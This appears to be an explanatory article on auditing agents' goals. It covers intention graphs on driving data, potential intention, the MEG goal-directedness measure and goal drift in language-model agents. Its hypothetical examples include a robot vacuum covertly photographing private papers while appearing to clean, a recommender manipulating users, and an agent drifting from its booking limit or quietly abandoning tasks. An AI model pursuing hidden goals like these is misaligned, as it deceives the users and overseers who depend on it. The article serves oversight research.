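The nuScenes maps show where the traffic lights are but not their colour, so Montese and colleagues assumed that every light was red. They report that the car fulfilled an attributed intention to slow down or stop at a light 83.6% of the time. (They give the same figure for stop signs and for pedestrians at crosswalks, which may be a copying error, though one of their tables confirms it for stop signs in daylight.) In the other 16.4% of cases, the light was probably green, though the driver could have run a red one. A driver who ran every red light would look the same in this graph as one who met only green lights. The thesis suggests using nuPlan, a larger dataset that records the colour of the lights.

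Two more apparent conflicts come from one scene. The car joins a main road and starts moving into a lane further left. Another car then cuts in from the far left without signalling, and the first car's driver brakes almost to a halt before completing the lane change.

The first oddity is that the driver begins to change lanes well before the graph shows any intention to do so. The researchers found that the map was missing part of a lane divider that exists on the real road, so the discretiser could not register that the car was changing lanes. An auditor might have concluded that the driver was drifting across the road for no reason.

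The second case is the braking, which the "why" question could not explain. Ten seconds into the scene, when the car has nearly stopped, the graph attributes to it an intention to change lanes to the *right*, with a value of 0.589, but no intention to avoid a crash. To add such a desire, the researchers would probably also need a new predicate, because the existing one records only that an object is in front, not that it is moving into the car's path.

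### What the agent could have achieved

The first thing to check when an intention value is low is whether the agent had any chance of a higher one. This is the purpose of Montese's *potential intention*, the highest intention value that any policy could reach from a state:

PI_d(s) = max of I_d(s) over all policies

An observer can calculate it backwards, much like the intention value. States in S_d get a value of 1, because the agent only has to take the fulfilling action. In any other state, the observer picks the action that leads to the best states on average:

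PI_d(s) = max over a of Σ P(s'|a,s) × PI_d(s')

The vacuum from the earlier 50-run example ran low on battery in half of its runs, reached the charger in 80% of those, and docked in 90% of the cases in which it got there. Suppose that it could not have done anything to stay switched on or avoid getting stuck:

| State | Intention | Potential intention | Intention / potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
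| Low battery, away from charger | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| Low battery, at charger | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.9 |

The intention values range from 0.36 to 0.90 only because the robot's circumstances change; in every state it achieves 90% of what is possible. If the worst policy would never recharge, the ratio of what the robot achieves to what is possible is the same as the intention-quotient of Cano Córdoba and colleagues.

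A potential of 0.9 with an intention of 0.1 means that the agent was able to fulfil the desire but did not pursue it effectively. It may have been pursuing a different goal, or it may have been too poorly trained to find the way. If both values are 0.1, the agent did as well as possible, but this doesn't show that it was pursuing the desire, because an agent indifferent to it might have done equally well.

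Montese has not yet published numerical results for the measure. One difficulty will be that a log contains only the actions the agent took. If a robot always turns away from the hall that leads to its charger, the log has no record of what happens when it goes through the hall, so its potential intention to recharge may come out as zero. The robot would then appear unable to recharge, when in fact it avoided the charger every time. The opposite error is also possible. If the robot tried an odd route once and happened to reach the charger, the graph gives that route a 100% chance of success, and taking the maximum favours such flukes.

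Montese also wants to use potential intention to work out an agent's priorities. Most existing methods assume that an agent pursues one goal at a time, but the driver who braked still wanted to change lanes; safety had become more urgent. An audit that allows for priorities would not count every postponed goal as a conflict.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Potential intention can't distinguish an agent that pursues another goal from one that is merely incompetent. One way to tell them apart is to measure how well each possible goal predicts what the agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a measure, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

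They start with a *utility function*, which gives a number to each outcome according to how good it would be for the hypothesised goal. They then model an agent that pursues this goal imperfectly:

P_β(a|s) = e^(β × Q(s,a)) / Σ e^(β × Q(s,a')), summed over all actions a'

Q(s,a) is roughly the utility that the agent can expect after taking action a. The number β sets how reliably it chooses well. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β increases it makes fewer mistakes. The measure uses whichever β predicts the real agent best, and compares its predictions with random guessing:

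MEG = max over β of the expected total of [log P_β(a|s) − log(1 / number of actions)]

MEG is summed over all the agent's decisions. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the side with cheese 80% of the time. With the best β, the predicted probability of going to the cheese side is also 0.8, and the average log probability of the mouse's actual choices is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

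A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score 0.69 too, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. This would be a serious problem for an audit, since an agent that reliably does the opposite of its stated objective would get the maximum score for goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues note that this is easily fixed by making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than a random one.

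They tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they made the agent act randomly more often, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero, both for the real goal and when a neural network searched for a goal that better explained its behaviour. An auditor would expect both scores to be low if the agent were incompetent. If it were pursuing something else, the score for the stated goal could be low while the search found a goal with a high score.

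In another test, the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The agent still behaved perfectly, but its score for the stated objective fell, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing that objective. The score from the search stayed high, because the agent always went to the *nearest* goal squares, which a narrower goal described better. A low score for the stated objective may therefore simply mean that the objective is easy to satisfy.

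A bad description can also make purposeful behaviour look random. If each frame near a stop sign is treated as a separate choice about whether to slow down, expert drivers who slow down in 45.2% of frames have a goal-directedness of about 0.005 out of a possible 0.69, where a fair coin would score 0. Expert drivers don't brake at random, but the discretiser leaves out the distance to the stop line, which probably strongly affects when they brake.

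Calculating MEG generally requires running other policies in the agent's environment, so an auditor who has only a log can't do it. MEG also describes the agent only in the situations it encountered. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice sends them to different places. They suggest that changing the agent's situation might separate its real goals from ones that only happen to fit its behaviour. For the infrared robot, putting a heater in the kitchen would do this.

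### Drift from an assigned goal

A conflict can also develop during a task. An agent that runs on a language model receives its goal as text and may work for hours, while its record of the task fills up with search results, error messages and its own earlier decisions. *Goal drift* is a gradual departure from the goal it was given. The simplest measure compares early and late behaviour:

Adherence = decisions that serve the assigned goal / decisions in which the agent could have served it

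Drift = adherence at the start − adherence later on

Suppose a company asks an agent to book 100 hotel rooms, each for under €120. The agent keeps to the limit in 19 of the first 20 bookings (95%) but only 13 of the last 20 (65%), an apparent drift of 30 percentage points. But if no room under €120 was left for six of the last 20, the agent kept to the limit in 13 of the 14 bookings where it could, or 93%, and the drift is only 2 points. Counting only the bookings where the agent could keep to the limit serves the same purpose as potential intention in the vacuum example.

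Later bookings may be harder for other reasons. A good control is to give the same 14 bookings to a fresh copy of the agent with the same instructions and no history. If the fresh copy does no better, the bookings are difficult and the agent has not drifted.

An agent can drift from its objectives by failing to act. If it stops booking rooms after the 80th, it makes no expensive bookings, so a count of violations would miss the problem. The execution-trace labels of Vineis and colleagues have a similar gap for abandoned requirements. An auditor should count the bookings the agent failed to attempt as well as those that broke the limit.

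MacDermott and colleagues observe that any agent that never acts randomly can look perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. Measuring effects, such as the prices of the rooms, is better. They also point out that when an agent takes instructions, the instruction has to be one of the variables. For example, a €140 room stops being a violation if the company raises its limit to €150 halfway through.

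### False alarms when violations are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose drivers approach stop signs 10,000 times and fail to stop 10 times. A detector that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful approaches will raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

The 90.2% fulfilment rate for ignoring stop signs does not contradict this. It is the chance that the car's behaviour will meet the researchers' definition of ignoring the sign, whether or not it would count as a traffic violation.

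Errors in the data have a similar effect. If there is a pedestrian in front of the car in 1% of frames, and the predicate wrongly reports one in 1% of the others, then about half of the reported pedestrians are not there. A driver who sensibly carries on in those frames will appear to be ignoring a pedestrian. Correct labels can also mislead. The thesis reported a "concerning tendency" to ignore pedestrians away from crosswalks, but suggested that many of them might be construction workers, who appear in several scenes.

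The best remedy is to look at the alarms. In the driving study, 3.2% of the frames in the 830 scenes is about 1,060 frames, or nine minutes of driving. One person could watch all the apparent stop-sign violations in an afternoon, including the seconds before and after each one. The auditor could then report the number of separate approaches to a stop sign and how many were real violations, which would be more useful than a percentage of frames.

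Violations are also easy to miss when the relevant situations are rare. An agent that misbehaves in a quarter of its encounters with cyclists has about a 6% chance of getting through ten of them without a fault. In the thesis, cars were travelling at high speed near a two-wheeler in less than 0.1% of frames, or under 17 seconds in total, which is far too little to establish that the drivers were careful around cyclists. An auditor who can control the agent's situation should stage more of the relevant encounters.

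### Goals that nobody listed

An audit with a fixed list of desires can find only the conflicts that somebody thought of. Others may be found in the time that the list doesn't explain, which was 24.3% of frames in the driving study. Much of this time may be harmless, since nearly all the listed desires require the car to be moving and drivers spend a lot of time waiting. The thesis had a longer list that included waiting at traffic lights and steering around obstacles. With that list and the most detailed discretiser, the method could attribute an intention 81.2% of the time.

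More worryingly, an agent may pursue another goal while fulfilling its stated objective. Suppose a robot vacuum cleans every room but always passes the owner's desk slowly enough to photograph the papers on it. Its intention to clean would be high and nearly always fulfilled, so there would be no unexplained time to investigate.

MacDermott and colleagues designed the search version of their measure for cases where the auditor has a suspicion but no exact hypothesis. Their example is a content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. The auditor chooses variables the agent might care about, and an algorithm searches for the utility function over those variables that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The result is a lower bound because the algorithm may miss the best utility function. The score can also be misleadingly low if the agent's real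 goal involves something the auditor didn't measure. In the vacuum example, a search over clean floors and battery charge would never reveal the photographs, but a search that included how long the camera pointed at the desk might.

A goal found this way may only be a means to another goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate step, the agent will score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the step as towards the outcome. An auditor can therefore detect a long-term goal without waiting for the agent to achieve it. But a high score for lingering at the desk would not show what the photographs were for.
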